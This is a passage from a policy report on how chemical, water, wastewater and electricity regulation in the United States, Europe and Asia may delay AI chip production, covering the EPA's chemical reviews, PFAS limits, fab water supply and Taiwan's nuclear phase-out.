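Few companies had applied by February 2026, and the EPA had accepted only one chemical for priority review, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026). The programme had therefore done little for chip supply in its first five months. If it grows, it may delay the review of some fab chemicals, because the EPA would review coolants ahead of them without necessarily hiring more reviewers.

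Environmental groups worry that the EPA will review chemicals less carefully when it gives them priority. The agency told Inside Climate News that this was "a ridiculous claim" and denied that it intends to get around the law (*EPA Moves to Prioritize Review of New Chemicals for Data Centers*). Only one application has been accepted, which is too few to show whether priority reviews are less careful.

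### The lawsuit over two semiconductor chemicals

On 14 August 2026, the Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United asked the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to review the EPA's approval of two chemicals for chipmaking. CHIPS Communities United is an alliance of unions, environmental advocates and local groups. Earthjustice represents both groups.

Perkins (2026) reports that the chemicals are photoacid generators and appear to be PFAS, though this is hard to know for certain because the EPA blacked out much of the documents. According to Common Dreams, the agency treats the chemicals' names as confidential business information, so the public knows them only by their notice numbers, P-26-0029 and P-26-0045.

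Earthjustice's *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals* lists cancer, neurological harm and sudden death among the possible harms the EPA identified, and Perkins adds eye corrosion and reproductive harm. An Earthjustice attorney told Perkins that the agency admits it doesn't know what level of exposure would be lethal. In the consent orders, the EPA concedes that the chemicals may present an unreasonable risk to workers and the public.

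The legal finding that a new chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" is routine. The EPA has made it for nearly every new chemical it has reviewed in 2026, and it leads to a consent order. TSCA still allows the chemical to be sold if the order restricts it enough to protect people.

The groups argue that the EPA broke the law by approving the chemicals without adequately assessing the danger to fab workers and nearby communities. Their best point is that an agency can't easily show that its restrictions are sufficient if it hasn't determined the size of the risk. The EPA can reply that the law expressly provides for missing information, and that it made the companies produce that information. The companies agreed to stop production after a set time unless they or an industry consortium submit certain test results (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Earthjustice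 left this condition out of its announcement.

Such orders are common for photoacid generators. In 2020, the EPA proposed rules for 27 of them that were already under consent orders. The rules limited manufacture to 18 months and required solid imports to come in sealed containers of up to 5 kilograms. The PAG Consortium (2020), whose members include Intel, Samsung, Micron and the main resist makers, supported the rules but asked for containers of up to 25 kilograms. The 2026 orders look like a continuation of this practice. Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether they were related to the order on data centres.

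Still, the EPA may have moved faster than it usually has in recent years. The "26" in the notice numbers refers to fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, so the agency took at most ten and a half months to review each chemical, though the law allows no more than 180 days.

The case appears to be pending. The same court decided two other TSCA cases in 2026. In May it sent a flame-retardant rule back to the EPA because the agency had too little evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. In August it rejected challenges to how the EPA considers persistent, toxic chemicals for exemptions from full review, as ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* reports. Neither ruling settles whether the agency may approve a photoacid generator before it knows the chemical's lethal dose.

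If the groups win, the court could cancel the approvals or tell the EPA to redo its assessment while sales continue. Cancellation would hurt any American fab that had built a process around either chemical, but fabs in Taiwan and South Korea could keep using them. The effect on AI chips is impossible to estimate while the chemicals' names and customers are secret. A ruling that the EPA must quantify every serious risk before approval would matter much more, because it would affect all new photoacid generators in the United States.

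### Whether the review delays AI chips

At the same March 2026 hearing, Senator Kevin Cramer said that, according to the chip industry, a new chipmaking chemical can require up to 15 years of testing in the United States. He said that approvals in Europe and Asia take less than three months, and that suppliers therefore don't send their leading-edge materials to the American market (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026).

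The 15-year figure is a misleading measure of delay. Consent orders let companies sell a chemical while they test it, so the figure probably includes tests that run for years after sales begin. Engler, who was there to criticise the EPA, blamed delays mainly on poor applications, limited resources, the EPA's errors and its reading of the law, rather than on missing data.

The tests can also affect which chemicals a fab uses. If a test comes late or goes badly, the chemical's maker may have to stop production, and there is often no drop-in replacement. A fab might therefore choose an older material that works less well but is already on the inventory. Statistics on review times would not capture this loss of performance.

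TSMC's Arizona site has some protection from review delays because it runs processes at least one generation behind Taiwan's. A supplier can file its US notice when a material enters production in Taiwan and use the years before Arizona needs it to get approval. A two-year review might then cause no delay, but a four-year review could hold up Arizona's use of a material already used in Taiwan. Intel develops its processes in the United States, so its suppliers don't get this extra time.

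Cramer also described a company, which he didn't name, that labels its newest products "non-TSCA", meaning that it develops them for every market except the United States. His example suggests that the review can affect where suppliers sell, but it doesn't involve a fab opening late. For now, a delay to an American fab would have a limited effect on AI compute, because Arizona supplies 10 to 12% of TSMC's advanced chips and Isaacs puts the American share of advanced memory manufacturing at about 2%. Isaacs expects the United States to have 28% of advanced logic capacity by 2032, and the same delay would then have a much larger effect.

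Isaacs asked Congress for a narrow approval route for low-volume chemicals used in tightly controlled fabs. He argued that closed tools, automated delivery and constant ventilation keep exposure low. Critics say the chemicals also pose risks outside the fab. Jane Williams of the Sierra Club pointed to the trucks that carry them by road and the incinerators that burn the waste. Whitehouse opposed parts of the draft law that might remove dangerous chemicals from review, but was willing to renew the fees separately.

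TSCA also lets the EPA restrict chemicals that fabs have used for decades. One is n-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent that strips photoresist and can harm unborn children. The EPA's 2024 proposal would let chipmakers keep using it if they protect their workers, so the rule would raise costs without stopping production.

### Lead in chip packages

The EU's RoHS directive caps lead at 0.1% of any single material in electrical equipment, such as the solder in one joint. The limit also covers imported accelerators.

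The exemption that matters most for AI chips covers lead solder between a processor die and its package. In a "flip-chip" package, the die sits face down on thousands of solder bumps. The die and the package expand by different amounts when they heat up, and lead solder is soft enough to absorb some of the strain. The strain is greater for large dies. When the EU narrowed the exemption for computers and most other equipment, it continued to exempt dies of at least 300 square millimetres, as well as large stacked dies and silicon interposers. Each of the two processor dies in Nvidia's B200 is more than twice the 300-square-millimetre minimum.

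Chipmakers can also make advanced processors without lead. Intel removed it from its processors with the 45-nanometre generation in 2007, and advanced packages now commonly use copper pillars with lead-free solder. If the EU ended the exemption, most accelerators would probably need little or no redesign.

RoHS exemptions expire, usually within five years, but the directive keeps companies from losing them suddenly. A company must apply for renewal at least 18 months before the expiry date, and the exemption stays in force until the European Commission decides. If the Commission refuses, companies get another 12 to 18 months before the exemption ends.

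The system can leave companies uncertain for years. An exemption for high-melting-point solders, which attach chips in power components, was due to expire in July 2021. The Commission didn't decide on its renewal until 2025, and the new exemptions last only until 2027. Companies could keep using the solder while they waited, but they didn't know whether they would have to replace it. This exemption may matter more for AI servers than the one for processors, because the servers contain many power components.

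There is no well-known case of RoHS delaying a high-end processor. In 2016, an exemption for lead solder in new servers lapsed, and manufacturers kept making servers with other solders. RoHS also excludes large fixed industrial tools, a category that should include most lithography and etching machines.

### Long-chain PFAS and American state laws

Some PFAS are already illegal in most products. These include long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (PFCAs), which have at least nine carbon atoms and build up in people and animals. The EU began to restrict those with nine to 14 carbons in 2023 but let fabs use them for lithography and etching until July 2025. Parties to the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty on persistent pollutants, agreed in 2025 to eliminate long-chain PFCAs, and the EU followed in 2026 by listing them in its own law on such pollutants.

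The listing should have little effect on AI chips, because the chip industry had already largely moved to PFAS with four carbons or fewer. The main risk is impurities, since these acids can form as by-products when factories make other fluorinated materials. The restriction that began in 2023 sets a general limit of 25 parts per billion for them, so a chipmaker might have to test parts or chemicals even if no long-chain PFAS were deliberately added.

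Several American states are also banning products with intentionally added PFAS. Maine and New Mexico will ban most such products from 2032, but exempt semiconductors, including those inside other equipment, and the materials used to make semiconductors. Minnesota's ban begins the same year and has no blanket exemption for semiconductors, but it allows PFAS where the state decides their use is "currently unavoidable".

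Minnesota would have good grounds to approve chips, but companies can't be sure until it does. If it refused, data centres in the state would have trouble buying new accelerators. The more likely burden is paperwork, because a company that sells servers nationally has to track definitions, exemptions and reporting duties that differ between states. A separate federal rule will require companies to report on PFAS they have made or imported. The EPA has postponed the start of reporting, which is now due to begin by January 2027 at the latest.

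### Gases for etching

The EU and the United States are both phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of strong greenhouse gases found mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Fabs use a few of them, including trifluoromethane, to etch wafers. Trifluoromethane's hydrogen atom makes it an HFC but also seems to keep it out of the proposed PFAS ban.

The EU's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases reduces the quota for HFCs to zero by 2050. The quota does not cover HFCs that a producer or importer supplies directly to a chipmaker for etching or for cleaning deposition chambers. A fab can therefore keep buying these gases as the quota shrinks, as long as the supplier documents their use.

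The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 cuts HFC production and imports by 85% by 2036. Unlike the EU, it keeps chipmakers' etching and chamber cleaning inside the national limit, but the EPA must give these uses all the allowances they need before it shares out the rest. Fabs must apply, and the EPA decides mainly on the basis of their past purchases. A new fab has none, so it must show that it is adding capacity. The EPA must review the arrangement at least every five years and has renewed it for chipmaking once, in 2025. A fab that opens in 2028 will run for decades, so it will need further renewals to keep this priority.

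Neither phase-down covers carbon tetrafluoride or the other etching gases that contain no hydrogen. These gases are among the hardest materials in a fab to replace, so leaving them out protects chipmakers from the most damaging shortage a climate law could cause.

The exemptions don't cover the HFCs in a fab's chillers. Many of the newer refrigerants that warm the climate less are PFAS under the EU's proposed definition. A European fab that replaced its chillers to comply with the climate law might then need a PFAS exemption to keep the new ones running.

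### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China

The governments that regulate most AI chip production also require companies to register new chemicals, but their procedures are lighter for small amounts.

| Place | Treatment of small amounts of a new chemical |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Short registration below 100 kg a year; simplified registration from 100 kg to 1 tonne |
| South Korea | Notification instead of registration below 1 tonne a year |
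| Japan | Official confirmation instead of full testing, up to 1 tonne a year nationwide |
| China | Filing of a record below 1 tonne a year; simplified registration from 1 to 10 tonnes |
| European Union | No registration below 1 tonne a year per company |
| United States | 30-day review for up to 10 tonnes a year, but not for PFAS |

The American low-volume limit is the most generous in the table, so Cramer's complaint doesn't apply to small-volume chemicals in general, but it is stronger for PFAS. A supplier could start selling a few hundred kilograms of a new fluorinated photoacid generator in Taiwan or South Korea after a short procedure, but might wait years for the review of its American notice. The American rule therefore gives chipmakers a reason to introduce new processes in Asia first, which TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix mostly do anyway.

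All four Asian governments restrict older PFAS such as PFOS, which the chip industry has already stopped using. Taiwan and South Korea also count the fluorinated gases that fabs release as greenhouse gas emissions, so a large chipmaker may have to pay for them. It can pay less by burning or capturing the gases after use, and neither government requires chipmakers to stop etching with them.

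## Water supply and wastewater permits

A fab needs a legal source of water and a permit to discharge wastewater. Water rules have mostly led chipmakers to recycle more and pay for new supplies, and even Taiwan's severe drought of 2021 did not visibly reduce chip output. The clearest delay was in South Korea, where a city held up a water pipeline to a large memory-chip site for about a year and a half. American discharge rules have had little effect on PFAS so far, because most permits don't limit them.

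### How much water a fab needs

Fabs make ultrapure water on site, usually from city water. Filters first remove particles and chlorine, which would damage the equipment downstream. The water then passes through reverse-osmosis membranes, which remove most salts and organic matter. Ultraviolet light breaks down the remaining organic molecules, other membranes draw out dissolved gases, and ion-exchange resins capture the last charged particles. After a final filter, the water circulates constantly because it would pick up contamination if it stood in a pipe.

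The consultancy Arcadis reports that reverse osmosis, which fabs use to purify water, rejects 10 to 35% of the water that enters it. At a 25% rejection rate, a fab needs 1,333 litres of city water for every 1,000 litres that pass the membranes, although it can use the rejected water elsewhere, such as in cooling towers.

In 2019, TSMC's plants in Taiwan used about 156,000 cubic metres of water a day. The company shipped the equivalent of 10.1 million 300-millimetre wafers that year, which works out to roughly 5,600 litres per wafer, averaged across old and new processes. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, which runs a leading-edge process, needs about 18,000 cubic metres a day before recycling. If it makes 30,000 wafers a month, the capacity Jones gives for the Arizona site, each wafer needs about 18,000 litres.

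The two figures per wafer are not directly comparable, because the Taiwanese one leaves out most recycled water. Withdrawal is the water a fab takes from a river, an aquifer or the city supply. Consumption is the part of that water the fab doesn't return, mainly because it evaporates in cooling towers. Reuse is water the fab cleans and uses again, which reduces withdrawal without changing how much the process needs.

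If a fab needs an amount U and recycles a share r, it withdraws U(1 − r). For the Phoenix fab, U is 18,000 cubic metres a day:

| Share recycled | Water withdrawn per day | Fabs that 18,000 m³ a day could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18,000 m³ | 1 |
| 50% | 9,000 m³ | 2 |
| 65% | 6,300 m³ | About 3 |
| 90% | 1,800 m³ | 10 |

The last improvements in the recycling rate stretch a fixed water supply the most, but they are also the hardest to make because they need extra treatment equipment. Evaporation also limits how much water a fab can recycle. If the cooling towers evaporated 1,800 cubic metres a day, the fab couldn't recycle more than 90% of its water even if it discharged no wastewater.

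A company's published recycling rate often can't be used directly in this formula, because some rates cover only the water used on wafers and some count the same water each time it is reused. Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2022) compared the sustainability reports of 16 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers in *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in*. They found that the manufacturers didn't always distinguish water use from consumption and rarely said whether their water was tap or recycled.

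### Taiwan's drought of 2021

Taiwan depends on typhoons to fill its reservoirs, and in 2020 none made landfall, for the first time in 56 years. The government began cutting off irrigation that autumn. By the spring of 2021 it had stopped supplying about 74,000 hectares, roughly a fifth of the island's irrigated land, and was compensating the farmers. In April, households in and around Taichung, where TSMC and Micron have fabs, began to lose their tap water for two days a week. Large industrial users there had to cut their water use by up to 15%.

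During the 2021 drought, TSMC saved water and hired tanker trucks to bring in more. Its shipments rose slightly, from about 3.36 million wafers in the first quarter to about 3.45 million in the second, when water restrictions were tightest. The fabs might have made a few more wafers with unlimited water, but any loss was too small to show in the company's figures. Rain ended the emergency in June.

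The shortage fell mainly on farms. A rice crop commonly takes around 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare, so the farmland left idle would have needed about 740 million cubic metres, 13 times what TSMC used in all of 2019. The reservoirs couldn't have supplied that much in a drought, but a small part of it was enough to keep the fabs running.

Taiwan's Water Act ranks farming above industry but lets the authorities change the order, which they did. This is good evidence that governments relax rules to meet chip demand, at least where they consider chips vital and can pay other users to go without water. The policy might not work in a longer drought, because households come first and the supply of farm water to transfer is limited.

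The margin may also be shrinking. The manufacturers that Roussilhe and colleagues studied increased their water use by 6.1% a year from 2015 to 2020, or about 34% in total. Roussilhe and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that dry-season freshwater use in central and southern Taiwan already exceeded the naturally sustainable level.

Taiwan's government has pushed chipmakers to use reclaimed water, which is city sewage or industrial wastewater treated well enough to use again. A 2015 law lets it require large new users in areas short of water to take part of their supply from reclaimed water. In 2021, TSMC won environmental approval for its 2-nanometre site at Baoshan, in Hsinchu, which was expected to need 98,000 cubic metres of water a day. The company promised to run the site entirely on reclaimed water by 2030. It began mass production on the 2-nanometre process in late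 2025, as planned, so the requirement changed the site's water system without delaying its chips.

Reclaimed water is harder to purify than river water. Urea from sewage is especially hard to remove because it is a small, uncharged molecule that passes through both reverse-osmosis membranes and ion-exchange resins. A fab has to add equipment to destroy it.

Since 2023, Taiwan has also charged large water users up to NT$3 per cubic metre in the dry season, with discounts for those that recycle more. At the full rate, a company that used 156,000 cubic metres a day for six months would pay about NT$85 million (less than US$3 million), which is too little to make any chipmaker cancel a fab.

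### Groundwater in Arizona and Kumamoto

Arizona has some of the strictest groundwater laws in the United States, but they have had little effect on TSMC. A 1980 law limits pumping around Phoenix, and developers there must show that new housing has enough water for 100 years. In June 2023, the state projected that groundwater would fall short of demand by about 4% over the next century, and it stopped approving new subdivisions that relied on groundwater. The halt didn't apply to factories. TSMC buys its water from the city of Phoenix, which gets nearly all of its supply from the Colorado, Salt and Verde rivers.

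The Colorado River is the greater risk. Arizona has had to take less water from it since 2022, and the canal that supplies Phoenix from the river has lower-priority water rights than many older users. The current rules for sharing shortages expire at the end of 2026. Deeper cuts would force Phoenix to decide who gets less, and the city could choose to protect the fab, as Taiwan's government did.

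TSMC planned to recycle about 65% of the first Arizona fab's water. It is building a treatment plant, which it expects to open in 2028, to raise the share to 90%. By the formula above, three fabs of the same size that recycled 90% would withdraw 5,400 cubic metres a day, less than one fab that recycled 65%. Water scarcity has changed the design of the Arizona site, but there is no good evidence that it delayed the site or reduced its planned capacity.

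The Japanese city of Kumamoto, with about 740,000 people, gets almost all its drinking water from the ground. TSMC's joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota opened a fab nearby in 2024 and expected to pump about 3.1 million cubic metres a year. The prefecture requires large users to help refill the aquifer, and in 2023 it raised the target from 10% of the water they pump to 100%.

Companies can meet the target by paying farmers to flood their fields. If ten centimetres of water a day soaked into the ground, flooding 100 hectares for about a month would replace the groundwater the fab pumps in a year. A chipmaker can afford this if enough farmland stays undeveloped, but the fab attracts housing and suppliers that compete for the land.

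The rule hasn't stopped or moved any capacity. TSMC started building its second Kumamoto fab late, but it blamed traffic. The first fab makes older kinds of chips for cars and cameras, so a delay there would hardly have affected AI. The second matters more to AI, since TSMC said in early 2026 that it planned to make 3-nanometre chips there.

### The pipeline to Yongin

SK hynix, which has led the market for high-bandwidth memory, is building four fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul. The first stage needs 265,000 cubic metres of water a day from the South Han River, far more than all of TSMC's Taiwanese plants used in 2019. The pipeline starts in the neighbouring city of Yeoju, which began withholding the permits for it in 2021. Yeoju had long accepted limits on its development to protect Seoul's drinking water, and it wanted something in return for supplying a project that would enrich Yongin.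 The national government brokered a deal in November 2022.

SK hynix started building the first fab in February 2025 and plans to open it in 2027. The 2019 plan was to start building in 2022. The water dispute can't account for the whole delay, because buying the land and getting other approvals also took longer than expected. Memory prices then collapsed, and SK hynix cut its investment by more than half in 2023. It might have postponed the fab that year even with a pipeline in place.

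SK hynix also found a partial replacement in 2024, when it decided to expand its Cheongju site to make more memory for AI. If high-bandwidth memory limits accelerator production before Yongin opens, an earlier fab could still have added to the supply. Of the water cases here, this dispute comes closest to unplanned compute policy, but nobody can say whether it reduced the number of accelerators made, or by how many.

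Samsung plans six more fabs at Yongin. The government expects the two companies' sites to eventually need about 1.07 million cubic metres of water a day, and the first stage of a new joint supply system isn't due until 2031. The government plans to draw some of the water from a dam built for hydropower. If the water didn't arrive on time, a large share of the world's future memory capacity would be delayed, and recycling could cover only part of the shortfall.

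### How American discharge permits work

Under the US Clean Water Act, the rules for a fab's wastewater depend on where it is discharged. A fab that discharges into a river needs a permit from the EPA or an authorised state. These permits last at most five years, according to EPA slides, although an expired permit can stay in force if the company applied for renewal in time. A fab that discharges into a city sewer is instead regulated by the sewage works under a pretreatment programme.

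Both kinds of permit start from national limits for each industry, called effluent guidelines, which the EPA bases on what available treatment equipment can achieve. A state or sewage works can add stricter limits to protect local water.

US federal limits on chipmaking wastewater cover few pollutants. According to the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, existing plants that discharge directly into surface waters may release up to 32 milligrams of fluoride per litre on any one day and an average of up to 17.4 over 30 days. They may also release up to 1.37 milligrams per litre of "total toxic organics", a sum of listed solvents and similar chemicals. Existing plants that discharge into sewers must meet only the toxic organics limit.

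EPA's wastewater rule for chipmakers sets no limit on PFAS, mainly because it dates from 1983 (EPA, *Electrical and Electronic Components Effluent Guidelines*). After reviewing the rule, the agency announced in 2023 that monitoring data showed no need to revise it, but acknowledged that its data on PFAS were "limited". In December 2024, it announced new studies of battery makers, waste-treatment centres, oil and gas extraction, and companies that process raw PFAS, but not of chipmaking (EPA, 2024).

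Better data may be slow to arrive. The EPA had planned to include electronics plants in a study of the PFAS that reach city sewage works. PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026) cites two former EPA officials who said the administration stalled a survey they had worked on of which industries discharge PFAS. This is probably the same study. Two weeks later, Wallace's *EPA pulls guidance to address PFAS in wastewater permits* (2026) reported that the agency had also withdrawn its 2022 guidance on PFAS in permits. Environmental groups warned of a "chilling effect" on states that might otherwise add PFAS conditions.

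States can still act without the guidance. The campaign group EWG confirmed this in *What the Building Chips in America Act could mean for public health* (2024), but found that no state had yet used its power to limit PFAS from chipmakers. Valley News reports that Vermont is one of the few states that require chipmakers to report the PFAS they release, though the state sets no limit on them.

The amount of PFAS measured in a fab's wastewater depends heavily on which chemicals are tested for. The permit for GlobalFoundries' fab at Essex Junction, Vermont, covered five PFAS. Sierra Club's *Community Groups Voice Concern over PFAS Discharges from GlobalFoundries Factory in Vermont* (2024) reports that testing the plant's wastewater for 40 PFAS found seven times as much in total. Academic researchers have found still more with methods that look for unknown PFAS as well as listed ones. A limit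 on five named chemicals could therefore leave most of a fab's PFAS discharge unregulated.

### What treatment can remove

Fabs already treat their wastewater for acids, fluoride and metals, but this treatment removes little of the PFAS. Activated carbon, the usual method for removing PFAS from drinking water, works best on long-chain PFAS. The short-chain PFAS that chipmakers now mostly use pass through a carbon filter sooner. Ion-exchange resins hold short-chain PFAS better, and Arcadis notes that reverse osmosis removes both kinds.

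None of these methods destroys PFAS. According to Wastewater Digest's *PFAS in semiconductor manufacturing*, current treatment mostly moves them into another waste, such as spent carbon or concentrated brine, which someone then has to burn or store. The article describes electrochemical oxidation, which breaks the molecules apart with an electric current, as a promising way to destroy them on site. The University of Illinois' *New review identifies pathways for managing PFAS waste in semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) announced a survey of such methods by researchers who had consulted industry and academia. Many of the technologies come from municipal water treatment and would need significant changes to handle fab wastewater, which contains many other chemicals.

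Wastewater containing PFAS is easier to treat before it mixes with other waste streams. If most of the PFAS came from lithography, a fab could collect that small stream separately instead of treating thousands of cubic metres of wastewater a day. GlobalFoundries plans to do this in Vermont with a separate line to a storage tank, according to Valley News, and wants to replace PFAS in one part of its process.

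Water recycling complicates discharge limits. If a fab releases a fixed weight of PFAS each day but halves its wastewater, the PFAS concentration doubles although the river receives no more PFAS. A concentration limit would penalise the fab for saving water, whereas a limit on grams per day would not.

### The dispute over PFAS limits

The environmental group Clean Water Action argues in *Microchips and PFAS* (2026), published in December, that state and local permitting authorities already have the power to control the industry's PFAS, so regulators don't need to wait for new federal limits. The report also calls for federal, state and local action. It comes out of a campaign that the group launched in 2025 with CHIPS Communities United and two other groups to examine fabs' discharge permits and organise local pressure on companies.

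That legal argument is sound. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) makes the same case for Virginia, and adds that treating pollution at the factory costs far less than removing it from drinking water, because a factory has less water to treat. Permits come up for renewal about every five years, so a state could add limits to existing fabs without passing a law. The state would still have to choose which PFAS to measure and show that the limits were achievable, and the federal government has just withdrawn its advice on how to do so.

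Before the report appeared, the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium and the Semiconductor Industry Association had said that fabs release only a small part of all PFAS pollution. The consortium surveyed wastewater from 26 fabs and found that each released about 4 grams of PFAS a day on average, EMSNow reported. The two groups put the whole electronics sector at about 1% of the European PFAS market, although the five countries behind the EU restriction later estimated its share of PFAS use at about 8%.

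Four grams a day is only about 1.5 kilograms a year, but PFAS are harmful at very low concentrations. In 10,000 cubic metres of wastewater, 4 grams comes to 400 parts per trillion. The EPA's drinking-water limit is 4 parts per trillion for each of the two best-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS. The comparison is imperfect because rivers dilute wastewater and fabs mostly release other PFAS. The four-gram average also covers only the PFAS that the laboratories tested for. The risk to a town that draws its water from a small river depends on the concentration in that river, not on the industry's share of national pollution.

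Adding PFAS to the 1983 list of toxic organics would accomplish nothing, because the limit of 1.37 milligrams per litre is about 3,400 times the concentration in this example. A useful limit would have to be new and much lower, and fabs would probably meet it by separating and treating their lithography waste.

Such a limit would more likely raise costs than reduce chip output. New fabs can be designed with the equipment, while old ones would need space and time to add it. A court could do more damage by cancelling a permit. Roach reports in *New Micron lawsuit reignites fight over New York fab* that opponents of Micron's planned New York fab have asked a court to do this.

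Regulators have occasionally stopped production over wastewater discharges. In December 2013, the Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung ordered ASE, the world's largest chip-packaging company, to shut down part of a plant that had released acidic wastewater containing nickel into a river. The shutdown lasted about a year. ASE moved some of the work to other plants, and its total revenue grew in 2014. A similar order today against one of the few plants that package AI accelerators would be much harder to work around.

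## Electricity supply and carbon rules

A large fab uses as much electricity as a city and runs day and night. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and now charges companies for their carbon emissions, but neither policy seems to have held back a fab. In South Korea, local opposition has delayed a key part of the power supply for the Yongin chip cluster by more than seven years, although no fab there is known to have waited for it yet. The Dutch grid lacks the capacity to connect many of the homes planned around Eindhoven, but ASML has secured power for its new campus there.

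### Why fabs use so much electricity

*A Practitioner of Green Power*, a chapter of TSMC's latest sustainability report, puts the company's 2025 energy use at 30,990 gigawatt-hours (GWh), 92.8% of it purchased electricity. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 300-millimetre wafers that year, which works out to about 1,900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of purchased electricity per wafer. At that rate, a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month draws an average of about 80 megawatts.

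Leading-edge wafers take more electricity to make than the average wafer, partly because they go through more steps. TSMC used 34.7 kWh per mask layer (one round of printing a pattern and building it into the wafer), which implies about 55 layers on an average wafer, and the newest processes have more.

Some of those layers also need extreme ultraviolet light, which is very inefficient to produce and use. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, and only a few percent of the laser's energy becomes useful light. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light that reaches it, which leaves less than 3% of the original light after ten mirrors.

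EUV machines use only a small part of a chipmaker's electricity. Asia Business Daily's *Bloomberg: "Taiwan's TSMC to Use One-Eighth of Total Power in 3 Years"* reported in 2022 that TSMC owned more than 80 of them. If 80 machines had each drawn one megawatt all year, they would have used about 700 GWh, or 3% of the company's energy in 2022. Most of the rest goes to thousands of other tools and to the equipment that cools the building, purifies water and moves clean-room air.

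Pollution control uses electricity too. Scrubbers that destroy waste gases from etching run at 700 to 1,000°C, and backup units stay that hot in case the main unit fails. TSMC saved 85 GWh a year by letting 2,444 backup units cool down until they are needed.

Fabs become more efficient as engineers learn to run a new process. TSMC's 3-nanometre process made 50% more product per kWh in its second year of volume production than in its first. But output has grown faster than efficiency, so TSMC's electricity use rose by 59% between 2021 and 2025. Roussilhe and colleagues found the same pattern among 16 Taiwanese manufacturers, whose electricity use grew by 8.9% a year from 2015 to 2020.

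TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity. Digital Citizen's *Taiwan’s Proposed Energy Law Could Force TSMC to Build More Power* gives that share for 2024, based on 25.55 billion kWh, although that amount matches TSMC's worldwide electricity use. The company's renewable-energy figures imply that its Taiwanese plants used about 25.8 billion kWh in 2025, also about 9% of Taiwan's electricity.

Forecasts of this share have been too high before. The forecast in the 2022 article was 12.5% by 2025. Taipei Times (2025) cites S&P Global Ratings figures of 8.4% for 2023 and a projected 23.7% for 2030. If Taiwan's total demand grows as its government expects, 23.7% would be about 76 billion kWh.

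The state utility, Taipower, expects much slower growth. TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) reports Taipower's internal estimate that the whole chip industry will use about 52 billion kWh in 2026 and 110 billion in 2035. At a constant growth rate, all chipmakers together would use about 73 billion kWh in 2030, less than the S&P projection implies for TSMC alone.

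### Telling a shortage from a rule

A fab can lack power because there are too few power stations or lines, or because a rule keeps it from using what exists. One way to tell is to ask whether the fab could get its electricity if the government dropped the rule and nobody built anything new. If so, the rule is the obstacle.

This test needs care because an old rule can cause a present shortage. If an official refuses a permit for grid equipment and later reverses the decision, the equipment will still be missing for years. The reason it is missing therefore also matters.

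Rules on nuclear power and transmission lines affect how much electricity can reach a fab, and connection queues determine who gets the available capacity. Renewable-energy duties and carbon prices mostly affect the price of electricity. Dutch nitrogen limits restrict construction even where power is plentiful.

### Taiwan's nuclear phase-out

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party came to power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. Its government let the 40-year licences of the island's six reactors expire, and the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025. Days earlier, the opposition-controlled legislature had changed the law to let reactors run for up to 60 years.

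In March 2026, Taipower applied to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the nuclear regulator finished its review in September but still requires safety inspections and further assessments. The economy minister has said the plant could run again as soon as 2028.

About 62% of voters in Taiwan's referendum on 28 November 2026 backed a return to nuclear power, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The opposition parties behind the referendum had argued that the chip and AI industries needed stable, affordable electricity. The result does not authorise a restart, and the cabinet responded that it would develop renewable energy faster.

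If restarted, Maanshan's two reactors could generate about 15 billion kWh a year, roughly 5% of Taiwan's electricity use and about a quarter of the demand growth Taipower expects from the chip industry between 2026 and 2035. Taiwan would still need many new power plants. Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth* reports that the government expects electricity demand to grow by 2.5% a year through 2035 and plans nearly 26 gigawatts (GW) of new thermal capacity.

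There is no sign so far that the nuclear phase-out has reduced AI chip production. TSMC reports uninterrupted production in 2025, the year the last reactor closed, and began making 2-nanometre chips on schedule. Taiwan's total electricity use fell by 0.3% that year even though its economy grew by 8.76%, which made it easier for Taipower to manage without Maanshan. Taipower stopped accepting applications for large new data centres in the north of the island in 2024, but it is not known to have refused power to a leading-edge fab.

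The phase-out has made Taiwan more dependent on imported gas, which is expensive and hard to store. By the end of August, Taipower's gas costs had risen more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) above pre-war levels (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). Taiwan keeps less than two weeks' supply of liquefied gas, whereas a reactor can run for about 18 months between refuellings. If a blockade or war interrupted gas shipments, the phase-out would make the resulting shortage worse.

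### Renewable-energy duties

Since 2021, Taiwanese law has required companies with contracts for more than 5 megawatts of power to obtain renewable capacity equal to 10% of the contracted amount, normally within five years. They can build it, buy renewable electricity, install storage or pay a fee instead.

The duty is much weaker than it sounds because it counts generating capacity rather than electricity produced. A fab with a 100-megawatt contract could comply by building 10 megawatts of solar panels, which in Taiwan would produce about 1.4 megawatts on average because the sun shines for only part of the day. TSMC already gets 11.4% of its Taiwanese electricity from renewable sources.

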